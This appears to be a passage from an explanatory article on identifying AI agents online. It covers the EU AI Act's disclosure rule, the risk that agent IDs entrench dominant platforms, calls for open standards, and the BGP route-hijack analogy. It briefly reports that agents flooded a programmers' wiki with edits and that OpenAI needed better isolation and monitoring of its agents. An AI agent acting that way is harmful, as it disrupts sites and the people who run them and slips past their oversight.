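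That helps only if the problem was missing information. OpenAI already knew whose agents were on the July board, and needed better isolation and monitoring. The administrator of DseWiki, the programmers' wiki that agents flooded with edits, would have benefited from an ID that traced the agents to OpenAI. But the administrator of an open wiki can't require IDs from agents without a way to distinguish them from people, and Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs unreliable for this.

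A duty on the companies behind agents might apply more widely than rules for each site. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that this notice could include an identifier. Such a notice could also tell RentAHuman's workers when software had posted a job.

Identification can also entrench large companies. A dominant platform might refuse to recognise rivals' IDs or prevent agents from taking their reputations elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Ruan has a similar concern about Meta's ownership of Moltbook. Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards that work across providers. Chan and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which has encouraged large platforms to work with competitors, but they say it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents. Ruan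 proposes voting systems that limit the power of the richest members, but acknowledges that fake accounts have already undermined such a system at the funding programme Gitcoin Grants.

An open standard can still be a weak one. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to find routes to one another and which did not verify the routes they announced. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country announced a false route to the site and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes, partly because each gains little until enough others have switched. A weak standard for agent IDs could be just as hard to replace once thousands of sites relied on it.
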